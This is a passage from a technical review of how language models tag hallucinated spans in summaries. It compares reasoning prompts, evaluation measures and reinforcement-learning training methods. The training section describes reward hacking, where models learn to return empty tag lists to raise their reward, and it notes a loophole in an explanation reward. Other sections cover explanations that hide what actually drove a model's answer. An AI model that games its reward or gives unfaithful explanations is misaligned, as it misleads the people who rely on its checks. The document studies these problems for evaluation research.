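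Kadotani and colleagues tested how natural the false sentences were by hiding the changed word and asking the model to fill the gap. It chose the same false word in 3.17% of cases. They note that this is about four times the chance rate and take it as a sign that the sentences resemble real hallucinations. But in nearly 97% of cases the model chose a different word. The study also did not compare these sentences with false sentences by other models, so it cannot show whether authorship made any difference.

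Its clearest result is that models found many more false sentences when they wrote out their reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo found only 21.9% of the false sentences, at almost the same precision (85.1%, compared with 83.8% with reasoning). Reasoning improved GPT-4 Turbo by a similar amount, from 23.3% to 58.4%. Kadotani and colleagues think that writing out the steps helped the models recall relevant facts. A model that tags a summary already has those facts in its input, so reasoning would have to help in some other way.

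## Tagging with and without an explanation

In direct tests so far, reasoning before tagging has rarely raised F1 by much, although it could help a model compare a summary with its source claim by claim. It has more often changed how much text models tag, usually reducing it. None of these tests scored models separately on text they had written themselves, so the results measure tagging in general.

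### Two prompts for the same summaries

Su and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024 with no built-in reasoning. They used two prompts for listing hallucinated spans, which differ only in that one requires numbered reasoning steps before the list. The table shows the models' scores on RAGTruth. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the amount of text the model tagged divided by the amount the annotators labelled.

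| Text | Model | Reasoning first | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tagged ÷ labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 7B | No | 0.289 | 0.145 | 0.193 | 0.50 |
| Summaries | 7B | Yes | 0.274 | 0.171 | 0.210 | 0.62 |
| Summaries | 14B | No | 0.280 | 0.362 | 0.315 | 1.29 |
| Summaries | 14B | Yes | 0.444 | 0.261 | 0.329 | 0.59 |
| Answers | 7B | No | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.62 |
| Answers | 7B | Yes | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.145 | 0.62 |
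| Business descriptions | 7B | No | 0.223 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.46 |
| Business descriptions | 7B | Yes | 0.325 | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.25 |
| Business descriptions | 14B | No | 0.228 | 0.398 | 0.290 | 1.75 |
| Business descriptions | 14B | Yes | 0.450 | 0.186 | 0.263 | 0.41 |

The table leaves out the 14B model's scores on answers because the published F1 scores there do not match the values calculated from the published precision and recall.

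On summaries, reasoning raised F1 by 0.017 for the smaller model and 0.014 for the larger one. The standard deviations of these scores are between 0.013 and 0.023, so both gains could easily be due to chance. But the larger model's precision rose by 0.164 and its recall fell by 0.101, and these changes are several times larger than the standard deviations would account for.

The larger model (14B) tagged less than half as much text when it reasoned first. Annotators labelled about 20 characters in the average summary in this test set. Without reasoning, the model tagged about 26 characters per summary, 7 of them labelled. With reasoning, it tagged about 12, 5 of them labelled. Reasoning therefore reduced the tagged text by about 14 characters per summary, but the labelled part of it by only about 2.

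Reasoning mostly removed false alarms, according to these labels. The gain in precision is worth the loss in recall if a program deletes whatever the model tags, but not if a person wants to find as many errors as possible. F1 doesn't show this change because it weighs precision and recall equally. The labels are incomplete, as the relabelled versions of RAGTruth showed, so some of the supposed false alarms that reasoning removed may have been correct tags.

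### The best of many attempts

Su and colleagues also ran each prompt many times on the same text. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so repeated runs produce different tags. Their measure, Span-F1@K, is the highest F1 that any of K runs achieves against the human labels. With one run, reasoning did not clearly help Qwen2.5-7B, and it only slightly helped Qwen3-8B, a newer model that can reason before it answers. As K grew towards 100, the scores with reasoning rose well above those without it. Results were similar for the 14B versions of both models.

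This means that models can reason their way to good tags on many texts where they usually fail, but a user won't necessarily get those tags. Suppose one tagger scores an F1 of 0.3 on a summary in every run, while another scores 0.9 in a third of its runs and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.3. If someone with the labels picks the best of ten runs, the first still scores 0.3, but the second has a 98% chance of scoring 0.9. A tagger can therefore score higher on this measure by being more erratic, as well as by being better.

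A user could not pick the best run, because that requires labels, and anyone who had labels would not need the tagger. A majority vote over the runs would not help the second tagger either, because its good tags appear in only a third of them. Clean summaries also inflate the measure. Of the 900 summaries in the test set, 696 have no labeled hallucinations, and for those any run that tags nothing counts as the best run.

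Su and colleagues took the result mainly as a reason to train a model to produce its good reasoning more often. The single-run figure is the relevant one for someone who prompts a model only once and hasn't trained it this way.

### Fewer tags after reasoning

Tagging dropped more sharply in Kasner and colleagues' tests on short texts generated from weather, phone and football data. They tried several prompts on 84 texts that they had annotated themselves. Their basic prompt asks for a one-sentence reason before each tag. One variation asks the model to think step by step before it starts the list, and another leaves out the reasons. For the F1 scores below, a tag must have the right error category as well as the right place.

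| Prompt | Llama 3.3: tags per text | Llama 3.3: F1 | DeepSeek-R1: tags per text | DeepSeek-R1: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reason before each tag | 2.4 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then the same | 0.8 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| No reasons | 2.2 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.24 |

Prompting Llama 3.3 to reason step by step cut the number of tags it produced by two thirds and its F1 by more than half. Kasner and colleagues write that the model tended to "overthink", leaving errors untagged when it could find an argument for them. The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hardly changed, presumably because it reasons before answering even without being asked.

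The prompt may have made the drop worse by telling the model to annotate only spans it is sure about. A model that writes out arguments on both sides will be sure less often, so it will skip more spans. Kasner and colleagues did not test the step-by-step prompt without this instruction, but anyone who cares more about missed errors than about false alarms should probably leave it out.

Dropping the short reasons made little difference to either model. A likely explanation is that the model has already opened an entry in its list of errors when it writes a reason, and the output format gives it no way to withdraw that entry. GPT-4o occasionally wrote a reason stating that the text agreed with the data and then tagged the text anyway. The reasoning could affect whether the model tags something only if it came before the entry, or if the entry had a field for a final verdict.

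Apart from Llama 3.3's sharp drop, these differences are small, and they come from 84 texts. Llama 3.3 may have tagged some of its own texts, since it was one of the four models that wrote texts for the wider experiment, but Kasner and colleagues do not score those separately.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Kasner and colleagues used only the basic prompt on their larger test set of 1,200 texts, but they compared different models. The most useful comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from Llama 3.3. The scores in this table don't take the error category into account.

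| | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags per text | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Texts with no tags | 7% | 44% | 29% |
| Precision | 0.365 | 0.532 | |
| Recall | 0.388 | 0.310 | |
| F1 | 0.377 | 0.392 | |

The reasoning model tagged less than half as often, with almost the same F1. Its precision was higher and its recall lower, the same trade-off as in Qwen2.5-14B. On machine translations, DeepSeek-R1 again tagged less than half as often as Llama 3.3, and their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.262 and 0.257.

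Kasner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better overall, and they do on the main measure, which also requires the error category to match. On the data texts, DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.233 and Llama 3.3 scores 0.181. But most of that lead comes from naming the type of error correctly, so it would be much smaller with a single "unsupported" tag. DeepSeek-R1 also took about ten times as long to process a text on the researchers' own machines.

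Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored well without reasoning. It did about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on the data texts and was the best of the six models on translations.

Kasner and colleagues also checked 216 tags from six models by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one. This gives a better idea of the tags' quality than the low F1 scores do. Half the tags were on the data texts and half on propaganda techniques. They rated 49.5% of the tags and 50.5% of the reasons given for them fully correct. On the data texts alone, 48% of the models' tags were fully correct, compared with 45% of 108 tags by paid human annotators.

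The models' correct tags often differed from the human annotations, overlapping with them by only 51% even when the category was ignored. A low F1 on this task therefore partly reflects how unreliable the reference labels are.

The advantage of reasoning models is clearer in the hand check than in F1. On the data texts, the reviewers judged 2 of the 54 tags by reasoning models to be plainly incorrect, compared with 24 of the 54 by the other models. The sample contains equal numbers of tags from each error category, so these figures don't estimate how often a typical tag is wrong. The difference is still large, and it fits the idea that reasoning mostly removes bad tags.

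### How reasoning leads a model to drop a tag

An example from Su and colleagues shows one way that reasoning can remove a correct tag. A generated description of a restaurant in Santa Barbara mentions catering services, which the business data does not list. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B began by summarizing the business data, but included catering services, which it had copied from the description it was checking. The claim then looked supported, and the model returned an empty list.

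GPT-4 seems to have made the same mistake in the 2023 study, when it approved the exam "in 4 hours". A prompt could make this mistake less likely by requiring a word-for-word quotation from the source for each claim, which a program can check against the source. Llama 3.3's overthinking is a different problem, because the model found the possible error and then reasoned that it wasn't one. A required quotation would do less to prevent that, since a model can quote a real sentence and still infer more than it supports.

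The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B tagged slightly more text in summaries after reasoning, although the change is small enough to be chance, and it tagged the same amount in answers. Among reasoning models, QwQ-32B tagged only about a quarter as much text in the summaries as RAGTruth's annotators did, with a recall of 0.120, but GPT-5 tagged nearly three times as much as the annotators. On Kasner and colleagues' data texts, o3-mini produced fewer tags than GPT-4o but had higher precision and recall, so a model can tag less without finding fewer errors.

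Reasoning did not consistently correct a model's initial bias. When asked to reason, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.3, which had tagged a lot, tagged less, and Qwen2.5-7B, which had tagged few summary spans, tagged slightly more. But the 7B model had also tagged very little in the business descriptions, and there reasoning cut its tags by almost half. It is safest to assume that asking for reasoning changes a tagger's threshold by an unpredictable amount, so a prompt that adds or removes reasoning needs a new test.

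Reasoning may also leave a model's initial judgment unchanged. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge the trustworthiness of sources, with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models responded to how methodical a source sounded and largely ignored whether its numbers were valid. Judging a source differs from comparing a summary with one, but wrong numbers are among the errors that a summary checker most needs to catch.

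### Earlier gains on yes-or-no judgements

Most of the evidence for explanations comes from an easier task, in which the model only decides whether a summary is faithful. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, asked GPT-3.5 for a yes or no on summaries from six collections. One prompt asked only for the answer, and the other asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries the model passed and the share of unfaithful ones it flagged.

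| Collection | Direct answer | Reasoning requested |
|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.3% | 74.3% |
| XSumFaith | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Polytope | 56.9% | 61.4% |
| FactCC | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| SummEval | 76.5% | 83.3% |
| FRANK | 80.9% | 82.6% |

The reasoning prompt did better on five of the six collections, but the model still missed many unfaithful summaries. On every collection except, it seems, XSumFaith, it passed more than 95% of the faithful summaries. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that it missed at least 28% of the unfaithful ones in each of those collections, and at least 72% in Polytope.

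The written reasoning can't explain the whole gain because GPT-3.5 often gave its verdict before its reasons, as Luo and colleagues note. In those cases, the prompt's wording may have produced the gain. *TofuEval* (2024), a later test on dialogue summaries, reports that asking models to explain before giving a yes-or-no label made no difference to their performance.

Reasoning could help more with a verdict than with tags for several reasons. A verdict given without reasoning is a single word, so the model has to compare the whole summary with the source before it writes anything, while writing a list of spans gives it some room to compare as it goes. A verdict also doesn't require the model to get span boundaries right, and it can be correct even if the model drops some tags. If a summary has three hallucinations and the model's reasoning leads it to dismiss two of them, its verdict is still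 right, but its recall on the spans falls to a third.

Later work found that reasoning has a drawback even for verdicts. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, on tasks that included deciding whether an answer was faithful to its source. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but when a model could flag no more than 1% of faithful answers, reasoning usually reduced the share of hallucinations it caught.

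To apply such a limit, the researchers flagged an answer only when the model's probability for the verdict "hallucinated" passed a threshold, which they raised until false alarms were rare enough. A detector based on Llama 3 8B that reasoned before giving its verdict caught 75.6% of the hallucinated answers from RAGTruth and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the faithful ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 6.9% of the hallucinated answers. After reasoning, the models were nearly certain of most verdicts, including the wrong ones, so raising the threshold could not separate correct flags from false alarms.

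Chegini and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each word to track the model's verdict. In the false alarms, the probability of "hallucinated" rose steadily as the reasoning continued. Reasoning therefore led the model towards a false flag in these cases, the opposite of its effect on Llama 3.3. But the researchers chose these cases because they ended as false alarms, so the average probability had to finish high. It might well fall in a set of missed hallucinations. The result is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning makes a model more certain of its verdict than that it makes a model flag more.

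Averaging the probabilities from the two modes worked about as well as the better mode, or better than both. At the 1% limit, on one set of questions about Covid, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of hallucinations without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. This set is an exception to the general finding, since reasoning helped even under the strict limit. Averaging requires access to the model's probabilities, and nobody seems to have tried it on spans.

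### Reasoning while writing the text

A model can also reason before the check, while it writes the text. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* that this often makes hallucinations harder to detect automatically.

Many of the tested detectors check a text without comparing it with a source. Some use signals from inside the model that wrote the text, such as how probable each word was, on the theory that a model is less confident when it makes something up. Others ask the model how certain it is, or generate several answers and check whether they agree. Reasoning interferes with the detectors that use internal signals because, once a model has written several steps that lead to an answer, the answer becomes highly probable even if it is wrong.

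On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6%. But the probability of the chosen answer became a worse predictor of whether that answer was right, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.76.

Detection got worse in 440 of 768 set-ups (57%) across four models, three styles of reasoning prompt, eight detectors and four datasets. This is only modest evidence of a general effect, since the count includes tiny declines. Cheng and colleagues report that methods that compare several answers held up best and methods that rely on the model's own assessment declined most. Their published counts only partly support this ranking. A method that asks the model whether its answer fits other answers it has generated got worse in 68 of 96 set-ups, but a method that reads internal signals got worse in just as many.

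On the dataset of news summaries, detection got worse in 109 of 168 set-ups across the seven detectors in the published breakdown. But Cheng and colleagues decided whether a summary was hallucinated by how closely it matched a human-written one, in wording or in meaning. Like ROUGE in the 2023 study, that test can mislabel both faithful and unfaithful summaries, so their results on summaries provide little evidence about unsupported spans.

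The main lesson for someone setting up a tagger is that a summariser that reasons first might give high confidence to a hallucination. One model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it added that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Tagging in a fresh session that contains only the source and the summary avoids at least part of this problem, because the earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

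### What an explanation does for a reader

An explanation can help a reader even if it doesn't improve the tags. If a model tags "voted to close the library" and notes that, according to the source, the vote was postponed, the reader knows which part of the source to check.

A reader can check a tag by comparing its explanation with the source, so it doesn't much matter whether the explanation describes what actually led the model to place the tag. This matters more when the reader has no time to look at the source, or wants to use the explanation to judge the model itself, for example to decide whether it would catch a similar error elsewhere.

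A model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written steps. One test, outlined in *Position* (2026), is to change the factor named as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model tagged the library clause because the source reports a postponement, the tag should disappear when the source is edited to say that the council voted to close the library. If the tag stays, the stated reason doesn't fully explain it.

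The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a related question. If A is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and B the accuracy with it, their measure is

gain = (B − A) / (1 − A)

which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has a gain of one third.

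They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of up to about a third. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the explanations seem to contain some information about how the model decides that an outsider couldn't infer from its answer.

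However, up to a third is far from complete. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained a moral decision by a principle against actively causing harm, then didn't follow that principle when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved. Its explanations never mentioned gender. The observers in these tests were other language models, so the results don't show how much people would learn from the explanations. None of the questions involved tagging a summary.

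Older evidence is less favourable. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested, among other things, whether a model could still reach its answer without the words it had labelled important. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and the paper concludes that such explanations should not be trusted in general. The models tested, such as Llama 2 and Falcon 40B, are long out of date.

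Another common test adds a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. According to Mayne and colleagues, such hints rarely mislead recent models, so the test no longer reveals much about them.

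A fluent but wrong explanation could also make a reader trust a bad result. None of these studies measured this with people reading tagged summaries, so the size of the risk is unknown. But wrong explanations were common in Kasner and colleagues' hand check, at least from the models of early 2025. On the data texts, the reviewers judged 31 of 108 explanations plainly incorrect, and 28 of those came from models without built-in reasoning.

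A bad reason for leaving a sentence untagged does more harm than a bad reason for a tag. A reader who looks up a wrongly tagged sentence loses a little time and keeps the sentence, but a reader who is told that a hallucinated sentence is correct may not look it up at all, and so miss the error. Qwen2.5-7B's account of the restaurant data would have reassured a reader about the catering services in this way. It therefore seems sensible to show readers a short reason with each tag, but not a paragraph explaining why the rest of the summary is fine.

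A reason is also easier to judge when it cites something specific. Luo and colleagues present one of GPT-3.5's explanations as false reasoning, but the model's verdict looks defensible. The summary said that Matteo Renzi, then Italy's prime minister, had won the latest stage of a vote in parliament, and GPT-3.5 accepted this because the lower house had approved the bill by 334 votes to 61. The researchers object that the bill was still held up because both houses had to approve it. But the article says that the lower house gave the bill final approval, and its remark about delays concerns Italian legislation in general. If the explanation hadn't cited the vote, a reader couldn't see why the verdict looks defensible.

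## Training a model to reason before it tags

A prompt can make a model reason before it tags, but training can also give it feedback by rewarding the attempts whose tags match human labels. On the news summaries in RAGTruth, models trained this way reach F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.58, well above the scores of the same models when only prompted. However, most of that gain also appears when a model learns from the labels without writing any reasoning.

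General training in reasoning already seems to help some models. Huang and Lane found that turning reasoning on raised F1 from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini. These gains are much larger than those for Qwen2.5, which has no built-in reasoning. On texts with no labelled hallucination, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.67. If such a text scores 1 when the model tags nothing and 0 otherwise, as is usual, reasoning prevented a false alarm on about half of them. OLMo-3-7B instead tagged too little, and reasoning raised its score on texts with hallucinations from 0.28 to 0.39.

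Reasoning models mostly practise on subjects such as maths and programming. Su and colleagues tested whether practice at tagging itself adds more.

### Rewarding the attempts that find the right spans

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model sees many examples of a task with the correct output and learns to reproduce that output. RAGTruth supplies the correct spans but no reasoning that leads to them, so a model has no reasoning to copy. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only needs a way to score the final answer. The method that Su and colleagues developed, RL4HS, works like this:

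1. The model reads a source and a summary and makes 16 separate attempts, each with its own reasoning and list of spans.
2. A program scores the spans in each attempt against the human labels.
3. The program compares each score with the average of the 16.
4. Training makes the text of the above-average attempts more likely, including the reasoning, and the text of the below-average attempts less likely.

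The score, or reward, is

reward = 1, if neither the model nor the annotators marked anything

reward = F1 of the model's spans, otherwise

and the amount by which training strengthens or weakens an attempt depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Apart from the span reward, this is a standard procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It only works if the 16 attempts differ in quality, because when they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Qwen2.5's best attempt out of many was much better with reasoning than without, so training had good attempts to reinforce.

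### Why the reward favours an empty list

The council summary shows how the reward can push a model towards tagging nothing. In this invented example, the model makes four attempts at tagging the summary that ends "and voted to close the library", and four at tagging a faithful version that ends after "road repairs". The attempts are scored by counting words.

| Attempt | Reward, hallucinated summary | Advantage | Reward, faithful summary | Advantage |
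|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "On Tuesday" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "4 million pounds" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "On Tuesday" and the last three words | 0.6 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

For the hallucinated summary, the average reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the last attempt has an advantage of (0.6 − 0.15)/0.26, or 1.73. Over both summaries, the average advantage is +0.58 for attempts with no tags and −0.19 for attempts with tags. Training therefore favours empty lists, even though half the summaries contain an error, because an empty list is completely right whenever the summary is faithful, while a tag earns a reward only if it is in the right place in a hallucinated summary.

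Su and colleagues found the same imbalance when they calculated the advantages for Qwen2.5-7B's actual attempts. As training with the standard method continued, precision stayed fairly high but recall fell. They call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list would not help. If the reward were 0.5 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation for the faithful summary would also halve, and the advantage would still be 1.73. The researchers instead multiply the advantages for faithful texts by 0.5 after dividing by the standard deviation, which they call class-aware policy optimization. In the example, the average advantage falls from +0.58 to +0.14 for an empty list and moves from −0.19 to −0.05 for the tagging attempts, so the preference for empty lists remains but is much weaker.

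They also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation and lowering the reward directly. The best of these versions had an average F1 of 0.547 across RAGTruth's three kinds of text, compared with 0.542 for the standard method and 0.559 for class-aware scaling.

### What the training achieved

These are the scores on summaries:

| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
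| Qwen2.5-7B | None, prompted to reason | 0.274 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.522 | 0.382 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, standard | 0.687 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, class-aware | 0.644 | 0.423 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None, prompted to reason | 0.444 | 0.261 | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fine-tuning, no reasoning | 0.576 | 0.487 | 0.527 |
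| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement, class-aware | 0.642 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

Reinforcement learning with reasoning scored higher than fine-tuning without it, by 0.068 for the 7B model and 0.049 for the 14B model. Both gaps are several times the standard deviations of the scores. But fine-tuning alone provided more than three quarters of the total improvement over the prompted models, and the fine-tuned 14B model scored slightly higher without reasoning than the 7B model did with it.

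Su and colleagues conclude that the learned reasoning is "highly beneficial". Their comparison can't quite establish this, because the two kinds of trained model differ in training method as well as reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards F1 directly, while fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the annotators' lists word for word. A model trained by reinforcement learning to tag without reasoning would separate the two effects, but the researchers did not train one.

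Class-aware scaling made no difference to F1 on summaries. Most of its benefit was on the business descriptions, where F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.604 because the model found more of the labelled text.

Even the best of these models leaves nearly half of the labelled text in summaries untagged. The 14B model tags about 16 characters per summary, 10 of which are labelled, while GPT-5 tags about 55, 14 of which are labelled. The 14B model is therefore better for a program that acts on the tags automatically, but GPT-5 is more useful to a person willing to check the tags, because it finds more of the labelled text.

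The skill carries over to some extent to kinds of text the model wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained the 7B model on two kinds of text and tested it on a third, it did better than GPT-4o mini and was competitive with GPT-5. But all three come from the same labelling project, so the model may have learned that project's labelling habits as well as how to check a text.

### Whether the trained reasoning is any good

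Before training, Qwen2.5-7B missed the unsupported claim about a restaurant's catering services. After training, it tagged the claim, but its reasoning was harder to follow. It wrote that the catering services might be a typing error, called several other claims confirmed without citing anything in the data, and added, "If it says catering services it seems suspicious."

Su and colleagues present this example as evidence that the reasoning is genuine and grounded in meaning, but a muddled explanation followed by a correct tag is weak evidence for that. The reward depends only on the spans, so training doesn't favour clear or accurate reasons, and the text would make a poor explanation for a reader. The researchers also note that the trained model commonly makes mistakes in its reasoning when it converts between the 24-hour and 12-hour clock.

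### A teacher that asks questions

Reinforcement learning has little to work with on hard examples. If every attempt misses the hallucination, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from that summary. Dong and colleagues designed their method, SOPO, to help with such cases by adding a teacher model during training:

1. The student, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, reasons about a summary and lists the spans.
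2. If its F1 is below 0.6, the teacher may step in, which happens 60% of the time. The teacher is a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and has the correct labels in its prompt.
3. The teacher points out the step where the reasoning first went wrong and asks a leading question, under instructions not to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again, making up to six attempts in all.

The reward is the average F1 of the attempts, reduced by 20% for each attempt after the first. The reduction discourages the student from relying on hints. For example, a student that scores 0.2 and then 0.8 averages 0.5, which the reduction lowers to 0.4. The teacher is used only during training, so a user runs only the small model.

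On summaries, SOPO's F1 was 0.557, with a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 0.462. A fine-tuned version of the same model scored 0.523, and the untrained model scored 0.470. Reinforcement learning without a teacher scored 0.532, with or without class-aware scaling.

In this comparison, the fine-tuned model also reasons before it tags, unlike the one in Su and colleagues' study. Reinforcement learning without a teacher added only 0.009 on summaries. The earlier gain of 0.068 for Qwen2.5-7B may have come largely from the reasoning rather than the training method. Qwen3-4B may also have had less to gain because its developer had already trained it to reason.

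Copying a teacher's reasoning worked much worse than practising with SOPO. Dong and colleagues gave the same 80B teacher 10,000 training examples with the correct labels, had it write reasoning for each, and trained a student to imitate it. Across all three kinds of text, this student scored an F1 of 0.501, compared with 0.633 for SOPO. Because the teacher already had the labels, its reasoning may have been a poor guide to finding them.

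The kind of feedback also affected F1. Across the three kinds of text, the guiding question alone gave an F1 of 0.623, while the analysis of the mistake alone gave 0.595. Letting the teacher reveal facts from the answer lowered F1 to 0.617, apparently because the student fitted the training examples too closely.

SOPO appears to beat standard reinforcement learning. Its average lead over ten test runs on all three kinds of text was 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.066. These runs used one trained copy of each model, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated. SOPO was slightly worse than the fine-tuned model at deciding which summaries contained any hallucination (F1 of 0.719 compared with 0.736), because it missed more of those summaries. Fine-tuning would have been enough for someone who only wants to know which summaries to reread.

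The model reasoned more briefly with SOPO than with standard reinforcement learning. It wrote an average of 751 tokens per text instead of 1,250, and took about half as long.

### Rewarding the explanation as well

RL4HS and SOPO reward only the tags, whereas *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model's explanation as well as its verdict. The model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, receives a document and a single claim. It writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then a verdict on whether the document supports the claim. It does not tag spans, although a user could apply it to a summary one claim at a time.

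The model first learned from examples with explanations by DeepSeek-V3.2. In the reinforcement stage, its reward was the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- The verdict is correct.
- A weaker model, the original Llama 3.1 8B, reaches the correct verdict when it reads the explanation together with the document and the claim.
- The output has the required format.

The second part treats an explanation as good if it helps someone less skilled judge the claim. This leaves a loophole, because an explanation could just state the verdict. If the weaker model copied that verdict, the explanation would earn the point whenever the verdict was right, however little it explained.

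FaithLens had an average F1 of 0.864 over 12 collections of claims, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.861 and far above the original Llama's 0.563. Without the explanation reward, its F1 was 0.857, so rewarding explanations improved the verdicts only slightly. The reward improved the explanations more, raising GPT-4.1's rating of their quality from 84.7 to 90.4 out of 100. GPT-4.1 rated the model's own unrewarded reasoning only 75.5 as an explanation, so reasoning that helps a model reach its verdict evidently doesn't always help a reader.

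People also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They found FaithLens's more helpful in 43% of cases, GPT-4o's more helpful in 13%, and the rest tied. For readability, though, they preferred GPT-4o's slightly more often.

GPT-4.1 rated only the explanations that came with correct verdicts. The scores therefore don't show how misleading the model's explanations are when its verdict is wrong, which is when an explanation can do the most harm.

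### A tagger that writes no reasoning

The small detector LettuceDetect does well without generating any text. Kovács and Recski (2025) built it on ModernBERT, a model that uses the context on both sides of each token instead of predicting text from left to right. LettuceDetect processes the source and the response together and gives each response token a probability of being hallucinated. It tags every token with a probability above 0.5 and joins neighbouring tagged tokens into spans. Because it labels the original tokens directly, it cannot miscopy a quote or silently correct an error.

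The larger version has 396 million parameters, about a tenth as many as SOPO, and can check 30 to 60 texts per second on a single graphics processor. This table shows F1 scores for each kind of text, all taken from Dong and colleagues. They recalculated the overall score for RL4HS to make it comparable with the others.

| Tagger | Parameters | Written reasoning | Summaries | Answers | Business descriptions | Overall |
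|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.4 billion | No | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| RL4HS | 14 billion | Yes | 0.576 | 0.548 | 0.626 | 0.583 |
| SOPO | 4 billion | Yes | 0.557 | 0.639 | 0.660 | 0.633 |

Overall, LettuceDetect scores about the same as an RL4HS model 35 times its size, and it has the highest score on answers. On summaries, it scores well below both models that reason, mainly because it finds only 35% of the labelled text. Written reasoning may therefore be worth the extra computation for summaries in particular, although these taggers also differ in size, design and training. Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, so anyone with longer contracts or reports would need to test it on those first.

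All three taggers were trained on RAGTruth's labels, which probably explains much of their lead over general-purpose models. But the annotators missed many hallucinations. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that tags a real error in a summary labelled as clean gets a reward of 0, and training makes such attempts less likely. A model can therefore learn to miss the kinds of error that the annotators missed, and this would not show in its score on labels from the same annotators. LettuceDetect has very low recall on the relabelled responses in RAGTruth++, as one would expect from training on incomplete labels.

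### Trained on other models' mistakes

None of these experiments had a model tag its own output. The responses in RAGTruth come from GPT, Llama 2 and Mistral models, so the Qwen models in RL4HS and SOPO were trained and tested on other models' mistakes. FaithLens judged claims from existing collections. LettuceDetect does not write text, so it can only check another model's work.

Training might help a model find hallucinations in its own summaries if it teaches the habit of comparing each claim with the source. Qwen2.5-7B's mistake about the catering services could happen with any text, including a model's own. But if a model misunderstood a source sentence when it wrote the summary, this practice may not stop it from misunderstanding the sentence again. Dong and colleagues say that a model evaluating its own output faces a conflict of roles, but they did not test this.

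Training a model on its own mistakes would require labels for them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) shows why these are hard to produce automatically. A small generator model writes hallucinated claims on purpose, and a detector learns to recognise them. Small generators struggle to mark correctly which words they made up, so a span reward like the one in RL4HS would not suit this set-up, and the detector's reward depends only on its verdict. Like the false sentences that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote on request, these claims may differ from real hallucinations.

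Even with suitable labels, it would be unclear what counts as self-tagging, because training changes the model. If a user trains one copy to tag and keeps the original for writing summaries, the tagger and the writer are different models. They may share many misreadings, but the tagger's score on RAGTruth would not measure how many.

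## Testing self-tagging and acting on the tags

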